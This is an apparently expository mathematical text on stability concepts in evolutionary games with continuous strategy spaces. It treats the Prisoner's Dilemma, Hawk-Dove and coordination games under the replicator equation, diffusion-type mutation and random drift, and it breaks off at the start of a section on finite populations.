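A rest state is Lyapunov stable if a population stays as close to it as we like, for all time, provided it starts close enough. It is attracting if every population that starts close enough converges to it. A state with both properties is asymptotically stable. A marble on a flat table is Lyapunov stable, since a small push moves it a little and it stays there, while a marble at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable, since it rolls back to the bottom.

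Selection cannot create types, so a population can converge to "everyone at $x^*$" only if it initially contains $x^*$ or types arbitrarily close to it. Strong convergence requires more, because the strong distance from everyone at $x^*$ is twice the share of individuals whose type is not exactly $x^*$. A population is therefore close in the strong sense only if most of its members are already at $x^*$, and it converges only if the share at $x^*$ goes to 1.

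A Prisoner's Dilemma population that starts evenly spread converges to all Defect in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. The share of exact defectors is always zero, so the strong distance to all Defect stays at 2, even when the mean probability of defecting is 0.999.

If 1 per cent of the population are pure defectors at the start and the rest are evenly spread, the population converges in both senses, but at very different speeds. With $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, the mean reaches 0.995 after about 96 units of time. Only half the individuals are pure defectors by then, so the strong distance is still 1.

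### Why a strict equilibrium can fail

When a game has finitely many types, a strict equilibrium, meaning a strategy that is the only best reply to itself, is always asymptotically stable. Oechssler and Riedel showed that this fails for a continuum, even when payoffs are smooth and the range of types is bounded. In their example $x$ runs from −1 to 1, and type $x$ earns $-x^4 + 4xy$ against type $y$. Against residents at 0, a newcomer at $x$ earns $-x^4$, which is less than the residents' 0. But if newcomers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, they also meet one another, and their advantage over the residents is

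$$4\varepsilon x^2 - x^4.$$

This is positive whenever $x^2 < 4\varepsilon$. For example, newcomers at $x = 0.1$ who start as one per cent of the population will grow until they are the whole population. However small the group of newcomers, some type close enough to 0 succeeds.

If only multiples of 0.1 are allowed, the equilibrium becomes stable again, because newcomers at 0.1 need a share above 0.25 per cent to destabilise it. With steps of 0.01, a share of 0.0025 per cent is enough. A finite grid can make a fragile equilibrium look stable, so Oechssler and Riedel take the example as a criticism of the stability concepts used for finitely many types, not of the continuum.

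Uninvadability is a condition that replaces strictness. A state is uninvadable if a single threshold share exists below which every group of newcomers, of one type or many, earns less than the residents. An ordinary ESS may have a different threshold for each kind of newcomer, and in the example those thresholds shrink to zero. Oechssler and Riedel proved that an uninvadable state in which everyone has the same type is Lyapunov stable in the strong sense. If payoffs are also continuous, populations that start close to this state in the strong sense converge to it in the weak sense.

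### All Defect and the two conventions

Consider a population in which everyone always plays action I, and let a share $\varepsilon$ of newcomers with mean $n$ arrive. The population mean becomes $1 - \varepsilon(1-n)$, and the residents earn more than the newcomers by

$$(1 - n)\bigl(A - (A-B)\,\varepsilon(1-n)\bigr).$$

As $n$ approaches 1, the newcomers' benefit from meeting one another shrinks faster than their loss against the residents, the reverse of what happens in Oechssler and Riedel's example. Newcomers very similar to the residents therefore pose no special danger, and the most dangerous are those furthest away, at $n = 0$.

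In the Prisoner's Dilemma the expression is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, so a population of defectors is uninvadable with the largest possible threshold, 1. In the coordination example, where $A = 2$ and $B = -1$, a population playing I resists any newcomers whose share is below 2/3, and a population playing II resists any whose share is below 1/3. If 10 per cent of a population playing II switch to always playing I, the mean probability of playing I is 0.1, which is below 1/3, so the newcomers die out.

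In these games, the result on strong stability goes beyond what the general theorem guarantees. Suppose a positive share $q$ of the population is exactly at $x = 1$ and the tilt $s$ grows without limit. That share becomes $q e^s/M(s)$, which tends to 1 because $e^{s(x-1)}$ tends to 0 for every other type. All Defect and the two conventions are therefore asymptotically stable in the strong sense.

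Stability in the weak sense needs a separate argument. Moving everyone in a population to $x = 1$ would take an average change in $x$ of $1 - m$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, and above the threshold in a coordination game, the mean $m$ never falls, so the population never moves further from that state. It converges to it if types at or arbitrarily close to 1 are present. If the highest type is 0.99, everyone ends up at 0.99, which is still close in the weak sense. The same reasoning applies to everyone playing II, with $m$ in place of $1 - m$.

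A small group of distant types can still overturn a convention when its threshold share is small. In Sigmund's game with a payoff of −100 for playing I against II, the state in which all play I is a strict equilibrium, but its threshold share is only 2/103, so 2 per cent of pure II-players are enough to overturn it. A shift by everybody from $x = 1$ to around 0.98 would have the same effect, provided that some variation remains, because payoffs depend only on the population mean.

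If payoffs curve with $x$, distant types can be much more harmful. Cressman (2004), in *Dynamic Stability of the Replicator Equation with Continuous Strategy Space*, discusses the payoff $-x^2 + x^2y^2$, for which type 0 does better than any other type between −1 and 1, whichever of the two is more common. But if types can be as large as 10, newcomers of type 10 take over a population of type 0 once they exceed 1 per cent of it, because they get such high payoffs when they meet each other. Cressman therefore restricts the theorems to starting populations whose types all lie near the equilibrium. When $x$ is a mixing probability, no two types can differ by more than 1, and the two conventions don't need the restriction as long as the mean starts on the right side of the threshold.

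### A condition made for the weak sense

In the later paper *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models*, Oechssler and Riedel showed that uninvadability does not guarantee stability in the weak sense for games in general. They proposed a stronger condition, evolutionary robustness. A state $P^*$ is evolutionarily robust if, for every other population $R$ that is close in the weak sense, members of $P^*$ would earn more against $R$ than members of $R$ earn on average. They proved that evolutionary robustness is enough for stability in doubly symmetric games, in which two players who meet always receive equal payoffs.

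The coordination example is already doubly symmetric. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not, since a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0, but adding a constant to one column of the payoff table leaves the dynamics unchanged. If everyone who meets a defector receives an extra 5, two defectors get 6 each, a defector and a cooperator get 5 each, and two cooperators get 3 each. The same kind of adjustment makes every game with two actions doubly symmetric, so the theorem covers all the games here.

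Cressman and Hofbauer explain that double symmetry helps because the population's average payoff then rises until the population reaches a rest state, so the average measures progress toward that state. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma the average rises from 3 to 6 as defection spreads, while in the original it falls from 3 to 1.

All Defect passes the robustness test, because a pure defector's payoff exceeds the average by $1 - m$ times the gain from defecting. Both conventions pass it too.

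### Everyone at V/C

In Hawk-Dove, the balance strategy's growth rate equals its advantage over the population average, which is $(B-A)(n-m^*)^2$ when the population mean is $n$. This is zero for every population with mean $m^*$, whatever types it contains. A population in which everyone plays $m^* = V/C$ therefore fails the robustness test, because other populations with the same mean can be arbitrarily close to it.

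Uninvadability fails for the same reason. If newcomers with mean $n$ make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, the residents' advantage over them is $\varepsilon(B-A)(n-m^*)^2$. With $V = 2$ and $C = 6$, the balance point $m^*$ is 1/3 and $B - A = 3$, so the residents' advantage over 1 per cent of newcomers is $0.03(n - 1/3)^2$, which is zero if the newcomers' mean is also 1/3.

- Pure Hawks earn less than the residents by $4\varepsilon/3$. They die out, but slowly, because their disadvantage shrinks with their numbers. Their share takes about 75 units of time to halve and eventually falls like $3/(4t)$.
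- A group of one third Hawks and two thirds Doves has the same mean as the residents and earns the same. It stays at 1 per cent.
- A group of half Hawks and half Doves is a little too aggressive. The Hawks decline and the Doves increase until the mean is back at 1/3, when Hawks make up 0.32 per cent of the population and Doves 0.63 per cent.

The last two populations never return to the state where everyone plays $V/C$, so that state is not asymptotically stable. Allowing only types close to $V/C$ does not change this. Cressman gives an example with three types, the ESS and one on each side of it at equal distances. The population is at rest whenever the two outer types are equally common.

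The state is still Lyapunov stable. In Hawk-Dove, the share of the balance type never falls. The strong distance from the state is twice the combined share of all other types, so it never grows.

It is also Lyapunov stable in the weak sense. If nearly everyone is just above $V/C$ and a few individuals are far from it, selection lowers the mean, so the distant aggressive types decline relative to those near $V/C$. The distant peaceful types increase only until the mean reaches $V/C$, and a small share of them is enough to bring it there. If everyone fights with probability 0.34 except for one pure Dove in a million, the Doves increase almost 20,000-fold but stop at 2 per cent of the population.

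The other rest states with mean $V/C$ have the same status. *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (Hingu, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju, 2016) proves that a state with finitely many types is Lyapunov stable in the strong sense if it does at least as well against every nearby population as that population does against itself, and asymptotically stable if it always does strictly better. A mixture of one third Hawks and two thirds Doves meets the first condition, because its advantage is also $(B-A)(n-m^*)^2$.

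The theorem does not cover smooth densities, but these are Lyapunov stable too. After a small disturbance, a small tilt $s$ brings the mean back and changes each type's share by at most a factor of $e^{|s|}$.

None of these rest states is asymptotically stable, because replacing 1 per cent of the population with a different mixture of the same mean gives another rest state. Even without this problem, a state with infinitely many types could not be asymptotically stable in the strong sense, according to Hingu and colleagues, who credit the 2009 proof to van Veelen and Spreij. We can always remove a group of its types with a tiny total share, and selection cannot bring them back.

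### The mean returns even if the population does not

Cressman reports that, in games with any finite number of actions, the mean strategy converges to an ESS if all types in the starting population are close enough to the ESS and if the ESS is an average of types that are present. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this property strong stability. The name is unrelated to the strong distance, and the property does not determine the final proportions of the individual types.

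With two actions, an ESS strictly between 0 and 1 is an average of the types present if there are types on both sides of it, or if the ESS itself is present. In Hawk-Dove, this condition is enough for convergence, however far the types are from $V/C$. A pure ESS such as $x = 1$ is an average only of itself, so it must be present. In a coordination game, the types must also be close enough to the ESS, since a population of pure I-players and pure II-players contains both ESSs and can converge to only one.

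Oechssler and Riedel write in their introduction that, with mixed strategies, the evolutionarily stable strategies are exactly the asymptotically stable rest points. In Hawk-Dove this is true of the mean strategy but not of the distribution of strategies. Their section on mixed strategies correctly states the result as a property of the mean.

In Hawk-Dove, then, the whole set of distributions with mean $V/C$ attracts nearby populations. If types lie on both sides of $V/C$, the population converges to a member of this set in both the strong and the weak sense, because its tilt has a finite limit. The condition matters even for populations very close to the set. When $V/C = 1/3$, a mixture of 98 per cent who fight with probability 0.34 and 2 per cent who never fight has mean $V/C$ to within rounding. Removing the Doves moves the population a strong distance of only 0.04, but everyone left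 fights with probability 0.34, so the population stays there. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok's description of the set as asymptotically stable needs this condition.

### Which terms agree

A strategy $x^*$ is a neighbourhood invader strategy if it earns more against any nearby type $y$ than $y$ earns against itself. In the study of evolution by small steps, $x^*$ is called a continuously stable strategy if it meets two conditions. When all residents are at $x^*$, nearby newcomers do worse than the residents, and when all residents are at a nearby $y$, newcomers slightly closer to $x^*$ do better than the residents.

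A type can meet one of these conditions but not the other when payoffs are nonlinear. Suppose type $x$ earns $-x^2 + 1.5xy$ against type $y$. The type 0 is continuously stable, because the best reply to $y$ is $0.75y$, which is closer to 0. But it is not a neighbourhood invader, because it earns 0 against $y$, less than the $0.5y^2$ that $y$ earns against itself. If 90 per cent of a population are at 0.1 and 10 per cent at 0, the type 0 dies out. If every type between 0 and 0.1 is present, the population moves down through them to 0. According to Cressman and colleagues, continuous stability is generally the relevant condition when the starting types have no gaps, and neighbourhood invasion is the relevant one when there may be gaps.

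With linear payoffs, a gap makes no such difference, because if a small change in strategy raises the payoff, a larger change in the same direction raises it more. Whether a distribution counts as stable then depends on how each definition of stability treats ties.

| Condition | All Defect and both conventions | Everyone at $V/C$ |
|---|---|---|
| ESS, against newcomers of a single type | yes | yes |
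| Neighbourhood invader | yes | yes |
| Continuously stable | yes | only if ties are allowed |
| Uninvadable | yes | no |
| Evolutionarily robust | yes | no |

A population in which everyone plays Hawk with probability $V/C$ fails two of the conditions outright. Both conditions allow newcomers of several types at once, and such a group can match the residents' mean without sharing their type. Even the ESS test gives a different answer if it allows such groups, as Oechssler and Riedel's definition does.

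In Hawk-Dove, every type earns the same against residents at $V/C$, so newcomers do exactly as well as residents. The second property of continuous stability holds because a type closer to $V/C$ always beats a resident further away on the same side. However, Cressman and Hofbauer's definition of continuous stability requires newcomers to do strictly worse. They acknowledge that important models are based on linear payoffs but set this case aside as degenerate, so their results on continuously stable strategies do not cover Hawk-Dove with mixing probabilities.

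## Adding mutation as diffusion along the strategy interval

Under selection alone, any distribution with mean $V/C$ is a rest point of the Hawk-Dove game, and none of these distributions attracts nearby ones. This result assumes that offspring copy their parent's mixing probability exactly. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok allowed small copying errors and found that the Hawk-Dove game then has a single rest point. These errors also maintain some cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can eliminate one of the two conventions in a coordination game.

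### From copying errors to a diffusion term

Suppose that an individual's mixing probability changes by a random step $\xi$ at rate $w(\xi)$ per unit of time. Type $x$ gains the individuals who step onto it from $x - \xi$ and loses those who step away, so mutation changes its density at the rate

$$\int w(\xi)\bigl[P(x-\xi,t) - P(x,t)\bigr]\,d\xi.$$

If the steps are short, we can replace $P(x-\xi,t)$ by its Taylor expansion, $P - \xi\,\partial P/\partial x + \tfrac12\xi^2\,\partial^2P/\partial x^2$. Upward and downward steps are equally likely, so the term in $\xi$ averages to zero and the term in $\xi^2$ is the first that survives. With selection included,

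$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)(x-m)P + \sigma\frac{\partial^2P}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac12\int\xi^2w(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

The diffusion coefficient $\sigma$ is half the mean squared change in $x$ per unit of time. The new term, which also describes heat spreading along a rod, lowers peaks in the density and fills valleys.

Nobody can mutate to a probability below 0 or above 1. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok therefore use reflecting ends, which means that the slope of $P$ is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. No individuals then flow out of the interval, and the shares still total 1. Multiplying the equation by $x$ and integrating gives the mean:

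$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)\mathrm{Var}(x) + \sigma\bigl(P(0,t) - P(1,t)\bigr).$$

The last term arises because types at the ends can only mutate inwards. If most of the population is near pure defection, mutation lowers the mean probability of defecting.

Most of the numerical results below use $\sigma = 0.001$, which is larger than it looks. It would result if each individual took five steps of length 0.02 per unit of time. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok use the same value in a bargaining game and describe it as 0.1 per cent of the population changing strategy a little in each time interval. If those individuals moved by 0.01, $\sigma$ would be $5 \times 10^{-8}$, 20,000 times smaller.

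### Rest states and Airy functions

At rest the time derivative is zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves

$$P'' + k(x-m)P = 0, \qquad k = \frac{B + (A-B)m}{\sigma},$$

so $k$ is the gain from action I measured in units of the mutation strength. Changing the variable from $x$ to $z = k^{1/3}(m - x)$ turns this into Airy's equation, $y''(z) = z\,y(z)$. It has two standard solutions, the Airy functions Ai and Bi. Both oscillate when $z$ is negative. When $z$ is positive, Ai falls rapidly towards zero and Bi grows without limit. The largest peak of Ai is at $z = -\eta_0$, where $\eta_0 = 1.0188$.

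A rest state is a weighted sum of the Airy functions Ai and Bi. Its slope must be zero at both ends of the interval, which fixes the ratio of the weights and leaves one equation for the mean. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok solved this equation numerically. Many of its solutions give densities that are negative somewhere, and they found at most three that do not.

There is a way to count the rest states without numerics. For each value of $k$, exactly one non-negative density solves the equation with flat ends. Call its mean $h(k)$. This function does not depend on the game, and a standard result about such equations gives

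$$k\,h(k) = \max_f\int_0^1\bigl(kx f^2 - f'^2\bigr)dx, \qquad \int_0^1f^2\,dx = 1.$$

For any fixed $f$ the integral is a straight line in $k$, so its maximum over $f$ is a convex function of $k$. This maximum is zero at $k = 0$, so its ratio to $k$, which is $h(k)$, increases with $k$, from 0 through $h(0) = 1/2$ to 1.

The rest states of a particular game are the solutions of

$$\sigma k = B + (A-B)\,h(k).$$

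The left side increases with $k$. In Hawk-Dove, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma with $A \le B$, the right side decreases or stays constant, so there is exactly one rest state for every $\sigma$ above zero. In a coordination game the right side also increases, so there can be more than one.

### Prisoner's Dilemma: a peak with a width

With $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the steady-state mean probability of defecting is 0.901. The density is highest at pure defection, but about 11 per cent of individuals cooperate more than a fifth of the time. The average payoff is 1.29, compared with 1 when everyone defects.

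For small $\sigma$ the Bi part is negligible and the density is the falling side of the Ai curve, with the peak at $x = 1$:

$$P(x) \propto \mathrm{Ai}\Bigl(\bigl(A/\sigma\bigr)^{1/3}(1-x) - \eta_0\Bigr), \qquad 1 - m \approx \eta_0\Bigl(\frac{\sigma}{A}\Bigr)^{1/3}.$$

The cube root comes from a balance between selection and mutation. A lineage whose $x$ is a distance $w$ below 1 falls behind pure defectors at rate $Aw$, while mutation spreads a lineage over that distance at a rate of about $\sigma/w^2$. The two rates are comparable when $w^3$ is about $\sigma/A$. Halving the remaining cooperation therefore requires mutation to be eight times weaker, and reducing it to 1 per cent with $A = 1$ requires a $\sigma$ of about one millionth.

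The diffusion approximation holds only if the mutational steps are short compared with the width of the peak. By the balance above, this requires each individual to mutate at a rate well above $2A$ times the step length. With rarer mutations, the equation is not reliable close to $x = 1$.

Mutation also shortens the last stage of the approach. Without it, an evenly spread population's distance from all Defect shrinks only as $1/(At)$. When $A = B$, the gain does not depend on the population, and with mutation the distance from the rest state eventually shrinks exponentially at a rate of about $2.23(A^2\sigma)^{1/3}$. For $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.001$ the rate is 0.22, so the remaining distance halves about every three units of time.

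The ends of the interval matter here. Alfaro and Carles (2014), in *Explicit solutions for replicator-mutator equations*, solved the same equation for a payoff proportional to $x$ over all real $x$. Because there is no best type, the population never settles. If it starts at a single type, its variance grows as $2\sigma t$, so its mean advances as $A\sigma t^2$ while the density flattens. From some starting densities with heavier tails, the solution drops to zero in finite time.

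### Hawk-Dove: mutation picks one distribution

With $A = -2$, $B = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the only rest state has a mean of 0.342, slightly above $V/C = 1/3$. Mutation pushes the population towards the uniform distribution, whose mean is 1/2, but selection almost cancels this effect.

As $\sigma$ goes to zero the mean tends to 1/3, but the density does not become a spike. The equation for rest states requires $h(k) = 1/3$ in the limit, and the solution is a finite value, $k = -27.4$. The density satisfies

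$$P'' = 27.4\,(x - \tfrac13)\,P.$$

The equilibrium density is flat at pure Dove, where its height is 1.97. It curves downwards until $x = 1/3$, then levels off to 0.28 at pure Hawk. Its variance is 0.062. Every mixing probability is present, and a quarter of the animals fight more than half the time. At equilibrium, the gain from fighting is $-27.4\sigma$, so the mean is about $1/3 + 9.1\sigma$, which agrees with the value of 0.342.

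When $V/C = 1/2$, the uniform distribution is at rest for every $\sigma$. Its mean is 1/2, so the gain is zero, and its density is 1 everywhere, so its second derivative is also zero. By the counting argument, there is no other rest state. Even very weak mutation therefore selects the population in which all degrees of aggressiveness are equally common.

That population takes a long time to appear. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok found in simulations that a population first settles near the distribution it would have reached without mutation, and then drifts to the selected one over a time of order $1/\sigma$. One case can be solved by hand. Take $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, and start from the density $1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi x)$, which has too many pure Hawks and pure Doves and too few animals in between. The density is symmetric about 1/2, so the gain is zero and stays zero. Only the diffusion term acts, and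 the solution is

$$P(x,t) = 1 + \tfrac12e^{-4\pi^2\sigma t}\cos(2\pi x).$$

With $\sigma = 0.0001$, the unevenness halves every 176 units of time, whereas selection would halve a small shift in the mean in about 4. The smaller $\sigma$ is, the longer the population would continue to reflect its starting distribution.

Bomze and Bürger had already shown in *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games* (1995) that mutation has this effect in general. In their model, mutation acts on populations of mixed strategies and turns a continuum of neutrally stable rest states into isolated, asymptotically stable ones. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok called their mutation term new in 2005. In a later paper, *An effective replicator equation for games with a continuous strategy set* (2013), they started from an equation that they credit to Bomze and Bürger and derived the diffusion term by approximating it for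 small steps.

The limit of weak mutation is therefore very different from no mutation. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* makes the general point that if a property of the replicator equation fails in the limit of rare mutations, arbitrarily small departures from perfect copying are enough to remove it. In Hawk-Dove, the permanent influence of the starting distribution disappears in this limit, while the mean of $V/C$ remains.

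Which distribution mutation selects depends on how mutation works, however weak it is. Suppose that mutants do not resemble their parents and draw a new $x$ evenly from the whole interval. Biologists call this the house-of-cards model. If $V/C = 1/3$, the rest state for very rare mutation is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 2.15\,(x - \frac13)},$$

which falls from 3.5 at pure Dove to 0.41 at pure Hawk, instead of from 1.97 to 0.28. Binmore and Samuelson (1996), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, make the general point that when rest states form a connected set, stability depends on small perturbations that the basic model leaves out. Chance in finite populations, which Nunn and colleagues study, is another such perturbation.

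### Coordination games: a critical mutation strength

With $A = 2$, $B = -1$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the coordination game has three rest states. Two are peaks, one near $x = 0$ with a mean of 0.118 and one near $x = 1$ with a mean of 0.915. The third has a mean of 0.323 and is spread over the whole interval. It is the counterpart of the Hawk-Dove rest state, since reversing the signs of $A$ and $B$ leaves the limit for small $\sigma$ unchanged. In simulations it is unstable, while the Hawk-Dove state is stable.

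Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok found three rest states at $\sigma = 0.0035$ and one at 0.0039, and put the critical value at about 0.0037. We can derive this number. The peak near $x = 0$ has a mean of about $\eta_0(\sigma/|g|)^{1/3}$, where $g$ is the gain from action I. The gain depends on the mean in turn, with $|g| = (A-B)(m^* - m)$. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma \approx \frac{(A-B)(m^* - m)\,m^3}{\eta_0^3}.$$

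As a function of $m$, the right side has a maximum at $m = \tfrac34m^*$, and no peak near $x = 0$ can exist if $\sigma$ is above that maximum:

$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{27}{256}\,\frac{(A-B)\,m^{*4}}{\eta_0^3} \approx 0.1\,(A-B)\,m^{*4}.$$

With $A - B = 3$ and $m^* = 1/3$ this is 0.0037. The peak disappears because mutation raises the mean, which makes action II less advantageous, and the weaker selection lets the peak spread further, raising the mean again. Once the mean passes 1/4, three quarters of the threshold $m^*$, selection is too weak to stop the spread.

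The 2005 paper gives conflicting answers about which convention survives. One passage states that for $A > |B|$ the rest state near $x = 0$ remains, and calls it risk-dominated, while the summary states that the risk-dominant one remains. The summary is right. Strong mutation makes the population almost uniform, so its mean is close to 1/2, where the gain is $(A+B)/2$. This gain is positive when action I is risk-dominant ($A > |B|$), so selection then moves the population towards $x = 1$.

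The equation $\sigma k = B + (A-B)h(k)$ makes this exact when $A > |B|$. At $k = 0$ the right side is $(A+B)/2$ and the left side is zero, and for large $k$ the left side is larger. The two sides are therefore equal at some positive $k$, so for every $\sigma$ there is a rest state with a mean above 1/2. At a negative $k$, equality requires $h(k) < m^*$. Since $m^*$ is below 1/2, $|k|$ must exceed some minimum $k_0$. The size of the right side is at most $|B|$ there, so there is no rest state on the side of action II when $\sigma$ is larger than $|B|/k_0$.

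In the example, a population stuck at the worse convention escapes if $\sigma$ rises to 0.0039, and ends with a mean of about 0.86. This outcome is good only because action I is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. In the stag hunt, where $A = 1$, $B = -3$ and the threshold is 3/4, hunting hare is risk-dominant. The same formula, with the distance from $x = 1$ instead of from 0, gives a critical $\sigma$ of about 0.0016, above which a population of stag hunters ends up hunting hare.

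If $A = -B$, neither convention is risk-dominant, and the even spread is a rest state at every $\sigma$. For $A = 1$ and $B = -1$, small disturbances of the even spread grow if $\sigma < 1/60$ and die out if $\sigma > 1/60$.

### Mutation between two pure types

The two-type model has its own version of mutation, in which each individual switches to the other pure action at rate $\sigma$:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(1-x_1)\bigl(B + (A-B)x_1\bigr) + \sigma(1 - 2x_1).$$

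Other work on two-action games uses the same term, such as *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022), where payoffs change with the environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, mutation slightly shifts the stable state. In the coordination example, the state near $x_1 = 0$ again disappears when mutation is strong enough. Setting the equation to zero gives $\sigma = x_1(1-x_1)(1-3x_1)/(1-2x_1)$, which has a maximum of 0.107 between 0 and 1/3. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok report this as a critical rate of about 0.11.

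The paper notes that 0.11 and 0.0037 are not comparable. In the two-type model $\sigma$ is the rate of jumps across the whole interval, and in the diffusion model it is half the mean squared change in $x$. Jumps of length 1 at rate 0.107 amount to a diffusion coefficient of 0.053, so units explain part of the difference. The remaining factor of about 14 arises because selection acts more weakly against small mutations. A mutant that switches to the other pure action bears the full payoff loss from miscoordinating, whereas one that changes its $x$ by 0.02 loses a fiftieth as much. Slightly deviant types therefore accumulate and raise the mean.

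### Vaughan's noise model

Vaughan, in *Evolutive Equilibrium Selection I*, uses a third kind of disturbance. The population again consists of two pure types, and its share of I-players, $x_1$, receives a small random push at every moment:

$$dx_1 = G(x_1)\,dt + \sqrt{2\sigma}\,dW, \qquad G(x_1) = x_1(1-x_1)\bigl(B + (A-B)x_1\bigr),$$

where $dW$ stands for the increments of a random walk in continuous time. (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok print the noise as $2\sigma\,dW$, but the square root is what fits their equation for the density.) The state is now a random number, and we can ask only how likely each value is. In the long run, with reflecting ends, the probability density is

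$$f(x_1) \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac1\sigma\int_0^{x_1}G(y)\,dy\Bigr).$$

The density peaks at the stable states of the two-type equation. Near all Defect the exponent is $-A(1-x_1)^2/(2\sigma)$, so the peak is half a bell curve with width $\sqrt{\sigma/A}$. In Hawk-Dove the peak around $V/C$ also has width proportional to $\sqrt\sigma$, and it shrinks to a point as the noise vanishes.

This density is easily mistaken for $P(x,t)$. Vaughan's density gives the probability that a population of pure Hawks and pure Doves has a certain share of Hawks, while the diffusion model's density gives the proportions of animals with different strategies within one population.

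| Mean frequency of action I at $\sigma = 0.001$ | Two types, switching | All mixing probabilities, diffusion | Two types, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma ($A = 1$, $B = 2$) | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.975 |
| Hawk-Dove ($A = -2$, $B = 1$) | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.331 |
| Coordination ($A = 2$, $B = -1$) | 0.001 or 0.9995 | 0.118 or 0.915 | 0.98 |

The table shows how each model behaves at one setting. It does not rank the models by how much they disturb the population, because the meaning of $\sigma$ differs between the columns.

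In the coordination game, the noise model has one long-run distribution instead of two. The integral of $G$ from 0 to 1 is $(A+B)/12$, so the density at $x_1 = 1$ is $e^{(A+B)/(12\sigma)}$ times the density at $x_1 = 0$. At $\sigma = 0.001$ this factor is about $10^{36}$, and the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant convention. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) reached the same selection result for a finite population with occasional mutations in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*.

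The starting state matters for a long time here as well. To leave the worse convention, the share of I-players has to drift up to 1/3 against selection. The expected wait grows like $e^{0.0154/\sigma}$ as $\sigma$ falls, a factor of about five million at $\sigma = 0.001$. With diffusion in place of noise, the population never leaves if $\sigma$ is below 0.0037. Above that value, selection and mutation move it out of the worse convention without chance fluctuations.

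### What is proved and what is simulated

Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok proved that the equation with mutation has a solution for all time, and that the density never becomes negative. They based their other claims about how populations change over time on simulations: that every population converges to a rest state, that the middle state of the coordination game is unstable, and that a Hawk-Dove population approaches its final state in two stages. They wrote that this two-stage behavior still needed more thorough analysis.

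Convergence is easy to prove when $A = B$. The payoff advantage of type $x$ is then $A(x-m)$, and the solution is $P = u/\int u\,dx$, where $u$ solves the linear equation $\partial u/\partial t = \sigma\,\partial^2u/\partial x^2 + Axu$. Its solution is a sum of fixed shapes, each growing at its own exponential rate. The fastest-growing shape, the principal eigenfunction, is positive everywhere, so every starting population contains some of it. It eventually dominates, and after rescaling it is the Airy curve.

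Most later proofs extend this argument to other kinds of fitness or mutation. Alfaro and Veruete (2018), in *Evolutionary branching via replicator-mutator equations*, let $x$ be any real number and assume that fitness falls without limit far from the centre, which confines the population as the reflecting ends did. They prove that the population converges to the principal eigenfunction. If fitness has two peaks, a population that starts with a single peak can split in two.

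Alfaro, Gabriel and Kavian (2021), in *Confining integro-differential equations originating from evolutionary biology*, replace diffusion with steps of finite size. They prove exponential convergence and, under stronger conditions, give a lower bound on its rate. With such steps, a positive share of the population may stay exactly at the best type if fitness has a sharp enough peak there. In their example, where fitness falls like $\sqrt{|x|}$, the peak is sharp enough when mutation is rare, but a linear fall, the case that matters for mixing probabilities, is not sharp enough.

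*Fast, slow convergence, and concentration in the house of cards replicator-mutator model* (2022) studies a model in which mutants do not resemble their parents. The population converges quickly, converges slowly, or concentrates on the fittest types, depending on the fitness function and the distribution of mutants.

In all three papers an individual's fitness depends only on its own type. In the games here it also depends on $m$ unless $A = B$, so the theorems do not apply directly to Hawk-Dove or coordination games. *Convergence to equilibrium for positive solutions of some mutation-selection model* (2013) is closer in one respect, because it treats a bounded domain with reflecting ends. In its model the total population can change, and the sign of a principal eigenvalue determines whether it dies out or persists.

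When payoffs depend on the opponent, proofs exist mainly for special forms of the payoff function. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2013) took payoffs of $-x^2 + 2axy$ on the whole real line and found that every starting density tends to a bell curve, whose mean goes to zero if $a < 1$ and to infinity if $a > 1$. Their method requires an unbounded line, and they expected the results to carry over to an interval but did not prove it. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) proves that, for any quadratic payoff, a density that starts as a bell curve remains one under selection and diffusion. Neither result covers the interval from 0 to 1, where the Hawk-Dove rest state is not a bell curve.

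For the diffusion equation, the counting argument proves that Hawk-Dove has only one possible end state. Convergence to that state has been proved in special cases, such as symmetric starting densities when $V/C = 1/2$, and otherwise rests on simulation. Bomze and Burger come closest to a general proof of convergence. They give simple conditions on the payoffs that ensure global stability under mutation, and they work through two-action games in detail.

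## Finite populations and random drift

The replicator equation leaves out chance as well as mutation. In a population of $K$ animals, some leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to payoff, so random drift changes the shares of the types even when all of them earn the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a coordination game away from its threshold, selection pushes towards one end of the interval, and in a large population drift barely changes the outcome. In Hawk-Dove, all types earn the same once the mean is $V/C$, so selection does not oppose drift between distributions with that mean, and which types remain depends on chance.

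### Fast return, slow drift

Nunn and colleagues model $K$ animals of three types, which play Hawk with probabilities $p_L < p_M < p_R$. At random moments two animals meet and compare the payoffs they can expect in the current population. Animal $i$ replaces animal $j$ with a copy of itself with probability

$$\frac12\Bigl(1 + \frac{\Pi_i - \Pi_j}{2C}\Bigr),$$

and otherwise $j$ replaces $i$. If the payoffs are equal, this is a coin toss. On average the shares follow the replicator equation, slowed down by a factor of $2C$, and chance adds fluctuations proportional to $1/\sqrt K$.

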